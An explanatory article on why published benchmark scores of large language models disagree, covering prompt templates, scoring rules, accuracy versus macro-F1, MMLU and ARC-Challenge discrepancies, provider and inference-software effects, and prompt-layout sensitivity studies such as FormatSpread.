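# Why zero-shot benchmark scores of large language models are hard to compare: prompt wording, evaluation protocols and scoring methods

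## What is a zero-shot score, and what choices go into it?

A zero-shot score measures how well a language model labels test items when its input contains no solved examples of the task. The task might be naming the topic of a news story, telling a favourable film review from a hostile one, or choosing the right answer to an exam question from four options. Developers use these scores to rank models, and people with a lot of text to sort use them to judge whether a model will do the job without training data. To compute a score, researchers put each item into a prompt, run the model on it, convert the output into one of the permitted labels and compare that label with the correct one. The dataset leaves most details of these steps open, so two teams can test the same model on the same data and report different scores.

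### Prompts, tokens and probabilities

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, which software first splits into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. After "The capital of France is", it gives "Paris" a much higher probability than "purple". To produce longer text, the software selects a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a blog post about a public ranking of open models, distinguishes two ways of getting a test answer from a model. A tester can compare the probabilities of the permitted answers as continuations of the prompt, or let the model write text and compare it with those answers.

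A zero-shot prompt contains the test item and sometimes an instruction. A few-shot prompt also contains a few other items with their correct labels. These examples do not change the model's parameters, but they show what an answer should look like. In an example from Hugging Face, the most probable next token after a multiple-choice exam question is the word "Zygote" rather than one of the answer letters. Putting a solved example before the question makes such an answer less likely.

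Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, a benchmark of 22 English classification datasets, calls a test "zero-shot" if no labelled examples from those datasets were used to train or select the model. He acknowledges that the model may still have seen the test items in its training text, because they are public.

The score also depends on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to continue text, so after a film review it may just continue the review. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions, and it usually receives its prompt inside a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's text from the model's. Many open models come in both forms, so readers can't tell which one was tested if a score is reported with only the model's family and size.

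### One news item, from dataset to label

AG News is a common test of topic classification. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built it from a corpus of 496,835 news articles. They took the four largest classes (world, sports, business, and science and technology), kept only the title and description of each article, and drew 30,000 training and 1,900 test items per class. This sampling made the classes equal in size, whereas an early version of the paper, *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), lists 81,456 world articles in the corpus and only 41,194 on science and technology.

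*A Multilingual Encoding Method for Text Classification and Dialect Identification* (2019) reprints an item from the AG News dataset titled "On front line of AIDS in Russia," with the description "An industrial city northwest of Moscow struggles as AIDS hits a broader population." The correct class is world. AG News has no health class, though a reader might well have chosen one. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gets this item right.

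The tester begins with the test split, the 7,600 items set aside for testing. A zero-shot test does not use the 120,000 training items. Aarab runs models on the whole official test split, but a tester with less computing time might draw 1,000 items at random. Both choices are reasonable, though the larger sample gives a more precise score. For a model with a true accuracy of 0.80, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points either way on 7,600 items and about 2.5 points on 1,000.

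The next choice is the prompt template, the fixed text with a slot for the item. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, used twenty templates for AG News. Ten are bare, with no instruction. One of these puts "The news article is about" after the item, so that the label would be the natural continuation. The other ten give an instruction, such as "Determine topic of the sentence using following options: world; sports; business; technology", then the item, then "Topic:". The bare template doesn't list the labels, so the model has no indication that "world" is a possible answer and "health" or "Russia" is not.

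The label words are the names the model sees for the classes. The instruction templates shorten the fourth class to "technology", though the dataset calls it "Sci/Tech", which better fits a story about a fossil find. A tester can also replace the names with letters. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested this zero-shot on five datasets, which did not include AG News. Averaged over nine open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen families, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, using letters lowered accuracy by between 3 and 6 percentage points. But Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate model in the study, lost almost nothing in one output format, scoring 0.798 with letters and 0.802 with full label names.

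The tester then has to choose the model's settings. The best known is temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature *T*, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. As *T* approaches 0, all the probability moves to the most likely token, so "temperature 0" in practice means always choosing that token. Pecher and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0 and limited their output to 50 tokens. *TextReasoningBench* (2026), a zero-shot comparison of reasoning strategies for text classification, used temperature 0.9 and ran each configuration five times. If a model gives "world" a probability of 0.6 and "business" 0.4 for the item about Russia, it will answer "world" every time at temperature 0, but "business" in about 39 per cent of runs at temperature 0.9.

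What remains is the scoring rule, which turns the model's output into a label.

One family of rules compares label probabilities. The tester runs the model on the prompt once, looks up the probability of each label word as the next token, and takes the highest. If "world" has 0.02, "business" 0.01 and the other two less, the item counts as world, although the model put more than 95 per cent of its probability on words that are no label at all. Pecher and colleagues point out that the rule ignores how small the numbers are. Labels of several tokens need an extra step. The probability of the whole label is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place:

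P(label | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Every factor is below 1, so a long label tends to get a lower product than a short one. This affects AG News, because its labels differ in length. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) gives their mean length as 1.5 tokens with a standard deviation of 0.87, which works out as three labels of one token and one of three. Testers can also choose to correct for length (normalisation) or for the model's prior preference for certain labels (calibration).

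In the other family of methods, the model writes a few words or sentences, and a program searches them for a label. The program that Pecher and colleagues used converts the text to lower case and looks for each label as a separate word. If it finds exactly one, that is the model's answer; otherwise the item gets no label and counts as a failure. "This is world news" would pass, but "International health news" and "world, though it has a business side" would both fail, even though a human marker might accept them. The rule for finding the label, known as answer extraction, can therefore determine whether an answer is marked right. The method needs no access to probabilities, which many commercial services withhold or show only for the most likely tokens.

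With recent models, the two families can agree closely. In the same nine-model average, Cook and Song measured an accuracy of 0.724 when they read a plain written label and 0.723 when they summed the log-probabilities of each label's tokens. However, they used a single prompt for each combination of method and dataset, and their prompts listed the permitted labels, so the result may not hold for prompts that don't list them.

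### From labels to a score: accuracy and macro-F1

Once every item has a predicted label, the tester has to summarize the results in one number. Accuracy is the share of items with the correct label. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a small class counts as much as a large one. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's items that the model labeled correctly.

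For example, a model might classify eight news items, two each from world, sports, business, and science and technology. It labels all the world and sports items and one business item correctly. It labels the other business item as world and both science and technology items as business.

| Class | Items | Predictions | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
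| Sports | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Business | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Science and technology | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of eight labels are correct, an accuracy of 0.625. Macro-F1 is (0.80 + 1.00 + 0.40 + 0) / 4 = 0.55, because the class that the model never predicted pulls the average down. (Its precision is strictly speaking 0 divided by 0, which testers by convention set to 0.)

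The gap between accuracy and macro-F1 widens when a model gives the same answer to everything. If a model labels all 7,600 AG News items "world", its accuracy is 0.25, because a quarter of the items belong to that class. The world class has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.40. The other three classes score 0, so macro-F1 is 0.40 / 4 = 0.10. ModernBERT-large comes very close to this in Aarab's zero-shot results for AG News, with an accuracy of 0.24 and a macro-F1 of 0.10. Its average precision of 0.06 and average recall of 0.25 are also what a single repeated answer would produce. ModernBERT-large is an encoder, a model that turns text into vectors and does not write, and Aarab included it as an untrained baseline.

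For models that can do the task, the choice of metric makes little difference on balanced data. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B, for example, gets 0.85 on both accuracy and macro-F1 in the same table. The choice matters more when the classes are unequal in size. On a two-class dataset of sexist and other remarks, Aarab reports an accuracy of 0.91 but a macro-F1 of 0.48 for BERT-large, another untrained encoder. These scores are close to what a model would get by putting nearly everything in the larger class.

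Macro-F1 also requires a decision about how to score unreadable answers. Accuracy counts them as wrong, but F1 depends on which wrong class was predicted, and an unreadable answer doesn't name one. Cook and Song spread these answers as evenly as they could over the wrong classes. This can have had little effect on the Gemma 4 scores, since only 0.22 per cent of the smallest version's answers and 0.01 per cent of the largest version's were unreadable.

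Two defensible choices at each step look like this:

| Step | One choice | Another |
|---|---|---|
| Test split | all 7,600 items | 1,000 at random |
| Prompt template | bare continuation | instruction with the options |
| Label words | "technology" | "Sci/Tech" |
| Model settings | temperature 0 | temperature 0.9 |
| Scoring rule | compare label probabilities | read the written answer |
| Metric | accuracy | macro-F1 |

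Six steps with two choices each make 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Sixteen of these are duplicates, because temperature has no effect when the tester only compares probabilities, so 48 distinct protocols remain. Using all twenty AG News templates instead of two raises the number to 480, not counting normalisation, calibration or variation in answer extraction. A tester also can't study each choice alone and add up the effects. Pecher and colleagues found that wrapping the prompt in a chat template raised accuracy when they read the written answer but lowered it when they compared label probabilities.

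### Multiple-choice tests as classification

A multiple-choice exam is also a classification task. Each question has a fixed set of answers, only one of which is correct, and the score is the share of correct picks. The best-known example is MMLU, which has four options per question and covers 57 subjects. Both families of scoring apply to it. Hugging Face describes three programs for running MMLU: one compares the probabilities of the letters A to D, another compares the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together, and the third lets the model write a letter.

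The four classes in AG News have fixed meanings, whereas the options in MMLU change with every question and the letter B only labels the answer next to it. Averaging F1 over the four letters would therefore give little information about what the model knows, so accuracy is the natural metric.

The difference in the prompt matters more. A multiple-choice prompt normally lists the options, so it defines the labels even without an instruction, as Pecher and colleagues note. The bare AG News template leaves the model to guess them. But a tester can list the options or leave them out for either kind of task. Aarab turns AG News into a multiple-choice question by listing the four classes behind letters. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense do the reverse with three question-answering tests. They use the cloze formulation, which leaves the options out of the prompt and scores the text of each one as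 a continuation of the question.

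## How much do published scores for the same model disagree?

In 2023, the MMLU score for LLaMA-65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, was about 15 percentage points lower on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. In the forum thread *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one user was able to reproduce the paper's score with HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford. Another pointed out that Meta had mentioned custom prompts but had not disclosed them.

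### Three ways of running MMLU

The leaderboard used the LM Evaluation Harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. (An evaluation harness is software that runs benchmarks on models under a set protocol.) Meta had adapted the code of the Berkeley team that created MMLU, known as the original implementation. Hugging Face ran both programs, and HELM as well, on eight open base models. All the runs were 5-shot, with five solved questions in front of each test question. The three programs differed in small details of the prompt and in how they scored the answer:

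| | Original | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line | names the subject | names the subject, with an extra space | none |
| Before the question | nothing | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Before the options | nothing | nothing | "Choices:" |
| Scoring rule | most probable of the four letters | letter the model writes | most probable full answer, letter and text |

The scores were as follows.

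| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.470 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 0.269 | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

Falcon-40B leads LLaMA-65B by 3.9 points in the Harness column but trails it by 7.8 and 6.6 points in the other two, where it also trails LLaMA-30B. No fixed correction would make the columns agree, because the Harness lowered the scores of strong models and raised those of weak ones. GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, does little better than guessing (0.25) under the other two programs but scores about 7 points higher under the Harness. The gap between the best and worst of the eight models is 38 points under the original implementation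 and HELM, but 19 under the Harness.

HELM and the original implementation use different scoring rules but nearly the same prompt, and their scores never differ by more than 2.4 points. The Harness differs in both wording and scoring rule, so these runs don't show how much of the 15-point difference comes from each. The rule is the more likely cause, because the wording changed only slightly. The Harness multiplies the probability of an answer's letter by the probability of its text given that letter. Suppose a model gives the correct letter, C, a probability of 0.5 and A 0.3. If the text of C is long and gets 0.5, while the shorter text of A gets 0.9, the products are 0.25 and 0.27. The Harness would then mark the model wrong, although the original implementation would mark it right.

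Users also suspected a software fault. One commenter in the thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* blamed how the leaderboard's version of the Harness tokenized text, and estimated that a later version would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average. The Harness's contributors then rewrote its MMLU test to match the original implementation, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models.

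The five solved examples in the prompt probably kept HELM's scores close to those from the original implementation. Without them, a base model would more often write something other than a letter, and only HELM would mark that wrong.

Published MMLU scores still differed after the leaderboard was repaired. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, compared developers' scores for 25 models with their own 5-shot runs. The two scores were within 1 point for 11 models, but Claude 2.1 fell from 78.5 to 73.5, which put it behind Qwen1.5-72B, with a reported score of 77.5 and a HELM score of 77.4. All eight closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored 1.4 to 5.0 points lower in HELM than their developers had reported, while 13 of the 17 open models scored slightly higher.

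This pattern may have arisen because developers of closed models chose prompts that suited their models, or because HELM's standard prompt suited those models badly. Mai and Liang had to adapt that prompt for Claude because Claude 2's API accepted only a chat format, and Claude 3 answered in whole sentences until they told it to reply with a single letter.

Some developers had also compared scores from openly different methods. Google compared Gemini Ultra's MMLU score of 90.04, obtained by having the model reason step by step before answering, with the 5-shot score of 86.4 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. With ordinary 5-shot prompts, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7, below GPT-4. Scores differed even when they were all labeled "5-shot MMLU". The smaller Gemini Pro has three such scores: 71.8 from Google, 70.0 from Mai and Liang, and 65.22 from an outside team.

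### Five published scores for Llama2-13B

Unlike MMLU, which comes with a standard set of five examples, ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 grade-school science questions, has no standard examples. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compiles published ARC-Challenge scores for seven base models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the papers on Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Falcon and OLMo, and Meta's model card for Llama 3. The last row below gives the paper's own results under its proposed protocol, which tries both formulations and keeps the better score. A question mark means that the source is unclear on the point.

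| Source | Shots | Formulation | Normalisation | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 paper | 0 | cloze | by characters | 45.9 | 49.4 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B paper | 0 | cloze? | ? | 43.2 | 48.8 | 55.5 | – |
| Falcon paper | 0 | cloze | by characters? | 45.9 | 49.4 | 54.9 | – |
| OLMo paper | 0 | cloze | by probability without the question | 48.5 | – | – | – |
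| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | cloze | by characters | 53.1 | 59.4 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3 model card | 25 | multiple-choice | none | 53.7 | 67.6 | – | 78.6 |
| Gu and colleagues | 5 | better of the two | varies | 54.2 | 67.3 | 78.6 | 79.3 |

The published scores for Llama2-13B range from 48.8 to 67.6, a spread of 18.8 points. About half of this spread is associated with the number of solved examples in the prompt. Meta's zero-shot score and the leaderboard's 25-shot score differ by 10.0 points, although both use the cloze formulation and normalise by characters. Most of the rest is associated with the formulation. At 25 shots, the model gains 8.2 points when the prompt lists the options and the tester scores the answer letter.

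This division is rough. Different teams produced the scores with their own templates and software, so unrecorded details may account for part of each difference. Changing the formulation also changes the normalisation, because answers scored as single letters don't need any. The table has no zero-shot multiple-choice score, so it doesn't show whether listing the options would help Llama2-13B as much without examples. The 0.6-point difference between Meta's and Mistral's zero-shot scores can't be attributed to a specific cause, because Mistral's formulation and normalisation are unclear. The Falcon paper reports the same figures as Meta for both Llama 2 models, but these may be copies, in which case they don't confirm Meta's scores.

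Changing the normalisation can affect a score almost as much as adding 25 examples to the prompt. MPT-7B, another base model in the collection, has a zero-shot cloze score of 42.6 when normalised by characters. Adding 25 examples raises it to 47.7. The score is 46.5 if the prompt stays zero-shot and each option's probability is divided by its probability without the question. Different teams measured these scores too, so other differences in their methods may have contributed to the gaps.

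The formulation also changes which model looks better, and by how much. On the leaderboard, Llama3-8B leads Llama2-13B by 0.8 points. Each score has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 2.8 points on 1,172 questions, so most readers would call this a tie. On Meta's model card, with the same number of examples in the prompt, the lead is 11.0 points. Listing the options added 18.4 points for Llama3-8B and 8.2 for Llama2-13B, but only 0.6 for Llama2-7B. Gu and colleagues attribute such differences to whether a base model has learned during training to answer by letter. Models without this skill score near chance when the options are listed, while the cloze formulation underestimates models that have it.

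### Prompts, providers and software in recent models

For models that reason at length before answering, wording seems to matter less. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, compared how four widely used software libraries run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. All four prompt templates are zero-shot. One ends with "Let's think step by step", two specify the exact form of the last line, and one is a simple request for the letter of the answer. The default temperature is 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth.

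Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and got average scores between 74 and 80 per cent. That six-point range equals 12 questions on this test, and repeated runs under a single setup varied by about as much. The experiment found no significant effect of prompt or temperature, but it was too small to rule out one of a few points.

Developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond agree fairly well with independent results. Epoch AI compared the published scores of eight leading models from 2023 to 2025, regardless of the prompts used, with scores from its own runs. GPT-5's published score was 85.7, compared with 84.5 in Epoch AI's run, and DeepSeek R1's was 71.5, compared with 71.7. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the standard errors were between 2.0 and 3.2 points,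 so a developer's score would have had to differ by roughly 4 to 6 points to reach significance. Such a comparison can detect gross exaggeration, but it would miss the smaller gaps that often separate neighbouring models in a ranking.

Much larger differences came from the choice of provider, the company that runs an open model for paying users. Anyone can download an open model's weights, but many testers rent access instead. Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond on several open models through different providers, held everything else constant and averaged four runs. GLM-4.6 scored around 80 per cent at two of 15 providers and below 40 per cent at two others, according to The Decoder's news report on the analysis, *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

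Epoch AI found mostly mundane causes. Some providers refused requests when traffic was heavy, and others returned empty or incomplete answers or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. A low token limit can sharply lower a score because a reasoning model may run out of tokens before it reaches its answer. On GPQA-Diamond, the largest gpt-oss model needs a limit above 32,000 tokens.

Epoch AI counted a request that still failed after three retries as a wrong answer, which it does not normally do in its published evaluations. A score below 40 per cent therefore reflects both the model's mistakes and the provider's failed requests. A tester who left out failed requests would report a higher score for the same responses. Providers handled the older Qwen3 noticeably better than GLM-4.6, so scores from the first weeks after a release, when interest is greatest, deserve the most suspicion.

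Providers' scores for the same model still differed in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models and providers, runs the official weights of several open models on its own machines and uses the results as a reference for each provider. On 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, the GLM-5.2 providers with the tightest token limits scored at most half the reference. But most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within the margin of error, so the gap depends on the model and the provider. Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, has responded with a tool for checking providers. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that the company publishes its own scores with the settings used. For example, its 98.4 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, is an average of 32 runs at temperature 1.0 with a limit of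 98,304 tokens.

Even testers who run a model themselves have to choose the software that computes its output. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on six of these programs. They kept the weights, prompts, hardware and numerical precision the same and had the programs always choose the most likely token. On GPQA-Diamond, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 3.5 to 8.6 points, depending on the model. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics with free-form answers, the gap reached 16.6 points for a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1. That model scored 78.5 with the reference software and 61.9 with Ollama, which is popular for running models on personal computers.

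Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to default settings, which a tester can correct, and partly to rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can determine which one is chosen, and all the text after it may change. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so this can happen at many points. A tester who only compares label probabilities avoids these later changes, though rounding can still change the answer to an item whose top two labels are nearly tied.

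The 16.6-point difference is an extreme case. Without Ollama, the same model's scores on GSM8K were within 5 points of each other, and the scores of Qwen3 4B differed by only 0.4 points across all six programs. Changing the program also rarely changed the order of the five models, whose scores were mostly far apart. The one reversal was on GPQA-Diamond, between two models whose scores differed by 2.5 points with the reference software. Pape and colleagues also found, in a survey of 35,000 machine learning papers, that researchers rarely name this software, so readers usually can't check whether it explains a model's small lead.

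### Scores copied from other papers

These differences would matter less if developers always tested rival models themselves. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open models. In 22 of them, the developers copied some or all of the rival models' scores from other reports. They ran all the models under one setup in only 8. Language models classified the reports for this study. A script confirmed that their quotations were real, but no person has checked the classifications, so the counts may be slightly off.

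*When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, includes 12 about benchmarks. In about half of them, users report difficulty reproducing published scores, often with the software and settings that the developers recommend. The sample is small, and users who succeed have less reason to post.

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested four models themselves and took scores for six others from public sources, listing the origin of every figure. For Qwen3.5-122B on AIME 2025, they found scores of 92.9 from Red Hat, 90.4 from NVIDIA and 89.5 from Li Auto. The competition has 30 problems, so the highest and lowest scores differ by about one problem.

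The model gpt-oss-120b scores 58.3 on Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations, in an NVIDIA report and 45.3 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard. In February 2026 the owner replaced the LLM judge, the model that marks the answers, and changed 54 of the questions. The lower score comes from the revised test, which kept the same name, so a reader who saw only the two numbers might conclude that one of them was wrong.

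Running every model under one protocol removes such mismatches, but the result still depends on the protocol. Türkoğlu notes that Mistral's developers did this for their 7B model. In their zero-shot ARC-Challenge scores, Mistral-7B leads Llama2-13B by 6.7 points. The lead is 0.6 points on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested both models with 25 shots, and 11.3 points in the 5-shot runs of Gu and colleagues. Although each comparison tested both models under the same conditions, a reader could conclude from one that the models are about equal and from another that Mistral-7B is far better.

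Researchers sometimes compare a new method with published scores because they can't rerun the rival method or want to know whether theirs reaches a published result. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) did this in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* for 24 papers on language processing, most of them about classifiers trained for one task. They replaced each paper's method with Jev, a commercial model that receives a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each. They gave Jev no solved examples, used the papers' own label definitions in its questions, and kept each paper's test items and metric where they could.

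Zero-shot Jev scored higher than the published method, or at most 0.5 points lower, on 12 of the 46 test sets. These were all 8 test sets where the published method had not been trained on the paper's own labelled data, and only 4 of the 38 where it had. Methods trained on that data have an advantage partly because they learn how the annotators used the labels. In one dataset of hateful posts, for example, annotators also applied the label "Incitement to Violence" to posts promoting hate groups, which the name does not suggest.

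Copying a paper's protocol was hard even for people who set out to do it. Šuppa and Kopčan list deviations for 18 of the 24 papers. For some, they had to rebuild the test set or drop items that were not in English. One paper gave no formula for its F1 score, so they assumed ordinary macro-F1. For another, they read the scores on one test set off a bar chart. They couldn't reproduce the headline result of a third paper, on labelling sentences in legal judgments, even from its released predictions, and they compared Jev with a different model from that paper instead.

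This kind of comparison can show that a zero-shot system reaches, or clearly misses, a published score on a given test. On INLI, a dataset with 4,000 test items about what a text implies, Jev scored 76.8 and the trained method scored 92.4 on the same items with the same metric. The gap of almost 16 points is far beyond sampling error, so this model with this question can't replace the trained classifier, though a better question might narrow the gap.

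Small differences in score support much weaker conclusions. On BIORC800, which has only 160 test items, Jev and the published method both scored 90.8, but a statistical test could not establish that the two were equal to within 1 point on this or any of the other 45 test sets. The published scores have no margins of error. They also come from methods that their developers had tuned, while Šuppa and Kopčan wrote one question per task and did not revise it.

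Comparisons with the papers' prompted language models are even less controlled, since both the model and the prompt differ. Jev did at least about as well as these baselines on 22 of 30 test sets, but the model, the prompt or both could explain that. The choice of baseline also matters. Šuppa and Kopčan normally used each paper's best zero-shot baseline, which put Jev below both the prompted model and the trained method on 17 test sets. When they also allowed few-shot baselines, that number rose to 22, although Jev's answers were the same.

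## How much does the wording or layout of the prompt change the score?

Published scores for the same model usually come from tests that differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the prompt's effect. To measure it, researchers change one feature of the prompt and rerun the test with the same model, test items and scoring rule. Some of these prompt changes also alter the task.

| What changes | Example | Does the task stay the same? |
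|---|---|---|
| Layout | "Topic: " becomes "TOPIC - " | Yes |
| Wording of the instruction | "Determine the topic" becomes "Choose the topic" | Yes, if the paraphrase is accurate |
| Order and symbols of the options | the correct answer moves from B to D | Yes, unless an option refers to others, as "all of the above" does |
| Wording of the test item | an exam question in other words | Only if the correct answer stays correct |
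| Extra words | "please" or "banana" after the question | Yes, though a stray noun may confuse a reader |
| Label words | "technology" becomes "Sci/Tech" | Not quite, because the names indicate what the classes cover |
| Rating scale | 0 to 10 becomes −5 to +5 | Not always |

If a score changes with the prompt's layout, the model is responding to a feature that carries no information about the task. A score change caused by different label words is harder to judge, because a model that answers differently may be interpreting both the old and new words correctly.

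### FormatSpread: changing only the layout

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a program that measures how much a model's accuracy varies between equivalent prompt layouts.

It relies on a grammar, a set of rules that defines which layouts are equivalent. The basic unit is a field, which consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A prompt joins several fields with a line break, a semicolon or some other spacing. If the prompt lists options, the grammar also covers their numbering (A, 1 or I) and the brackets around it. Two layouts are equivalent if they differ only in capitals, separators, spacing or numbering. "Passage: … Answer: …" is equivalent to "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …", but not to "Text: … Answer: …". Further rules exclude combinations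 that few people would write, such as a line break after each descriptor but none between the fields.

The program then draws a random sample of layouts and looks for the best and the worst. The difference between them is the spread:

spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

Testing 320 layouts on 1,000 items each would take 320,000 model runs. FormatSpread avoids most of them by using Thompson sampling, a method of dividing a limited number of trials among competing options. It keeps a probability distribution over each layout's true accuracy, based on the right and wrong answers so far. In each round it draws one value at random from every distribution, tests the layout with the highest draw on a new batch of items and updates that layout's distribution. Layouts that have done well are tested more often, but a layout with few trials has a wide distribution, so it can still produce the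 highest draw. After using half its runs to find the best layout, the program searches for the worst in the same way, testing the layout with the lowest draw. With 51,200 runs, the estimate came within 1 point of the true spread. Dividing the runs equally among the layouts left an error of up to 4 points.

Sclar and colleagues used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. All the results are few-shot, with one or five solved examples in most prompts. For open models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families, the median spread over ten layouts was 7.5 points. Searches over 320 layouts gave the following spreads, in percentage points:

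| | LLaMA-2-70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median task | 17.1 | 6.4 |
| Mean of all tasks | 22.1 | 11.0 |
| Top quarter of tasks, at least | 29.2 | 14.8 |
| Largest | 87.6 | 56.2 |

The best-known figure from this work, a gap of 76 points, is the maximum for LLaMA-2-13B and about ten times the typical spread. Testing more layouts also tends to widen the spread, because a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme one. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 to 20 layouts would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17 per cent of tasks. The two columns above don't compare the models fairly, because the testers compared label probabilities for LLaMA-2-70B but had to match the beginning of the written answer for GPT-3.5.

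Very small changes to a prompt can have a large effect on accuracy. In a task that sorts stereotypes into four types, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 0.043 to 0.826. Random guessing would give about 0.25, so with the colons the model was probably choosing one rare type almost every time. In another task, writing "comment" and "answer" in lower case instead of capitals raised accuracy from 0.614 to 0.714. These are selected examples, and most such changes had smaller effects. Only 11 per cent of single changes moved accuracy by 5 points or more when the testers compared the probabilities of the possible answers, and 24 per cent did when they matched the model's written answers.

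A layout that suits one model may not suit another, so a tester can't avoid the problem by using one good layout for every model. When LLaMA-2-70B and LLaMA-2-13B differed by at least 2 points under one layout, the probability that another layout would reverse their order by at least 2 points was 14 per cent. In 76 per cent of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant, so a significance test under a single layout would have given false confidence.

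### Layout effects in newer models

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, used the same kinds of layout change to compare methods for making models less sensitive to them. Their prompts had two solved examples, so these results are few-shot as well. The main experiments covered 52 tasks, ten layouts and eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The testers also ran two much larger models on ten of the tasks:

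| Model | Accuracy | Mean spread, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.563 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.605 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.741 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.624 | 3.2 |

The larger models' scores varied much less, although their spreads still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. A spread can't be negative, so even a few answers that flip at random can produce one. Such flips may account for part of the remaining 3 to 5 points.

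*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues) found across 132,000 prompt variants that models with higher average performance tend to have lower variance. Some of this is unavoidable, since a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary. But that can't explain the result for GPT-4.1, which was only 2 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B and had one-sixth of the spread in its scores.

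The scoring method may explain more of the gap. Seleznyov and colleagues scored Qwen 2.5 7B in two ways on all 52 tasks. The standard deviation of its accuracy across layouts was about 7 points when they matched its written answers exactly, but only 2 points when they compared label probabilities. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 16 and 1.5 points. In the comparison with the larger models, the small models' accuracy varied about as much as it did under exact matching, so some of their apparent sensitivity to layout may be a failure to write the label in the expected form.

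The remedies had mixed success. Batch calibration, which subtracts each label's average log-probability over a batch of test items, significantly reduced the spread for six of the eight small models and raised the accuracy of all eight. It did badly when one class made up 90 per cent of the items, because it pushes predictions towards equal class sizes. Averaging the label probabilities over several layouts reduced the spread for four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad layout could distort the average. Fine-tuning on many layouts improved accuracy but reduced the spread for only one model.

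Most of these methods need label probabilities. For DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1, the testers instead ran each item under several layouts and took the most common answer. This reduced the mean spread to 2.8 and 1.8 points respectively without lowering accuracy, but it required several runs per item.

### Order and symbols of multiple-choice options

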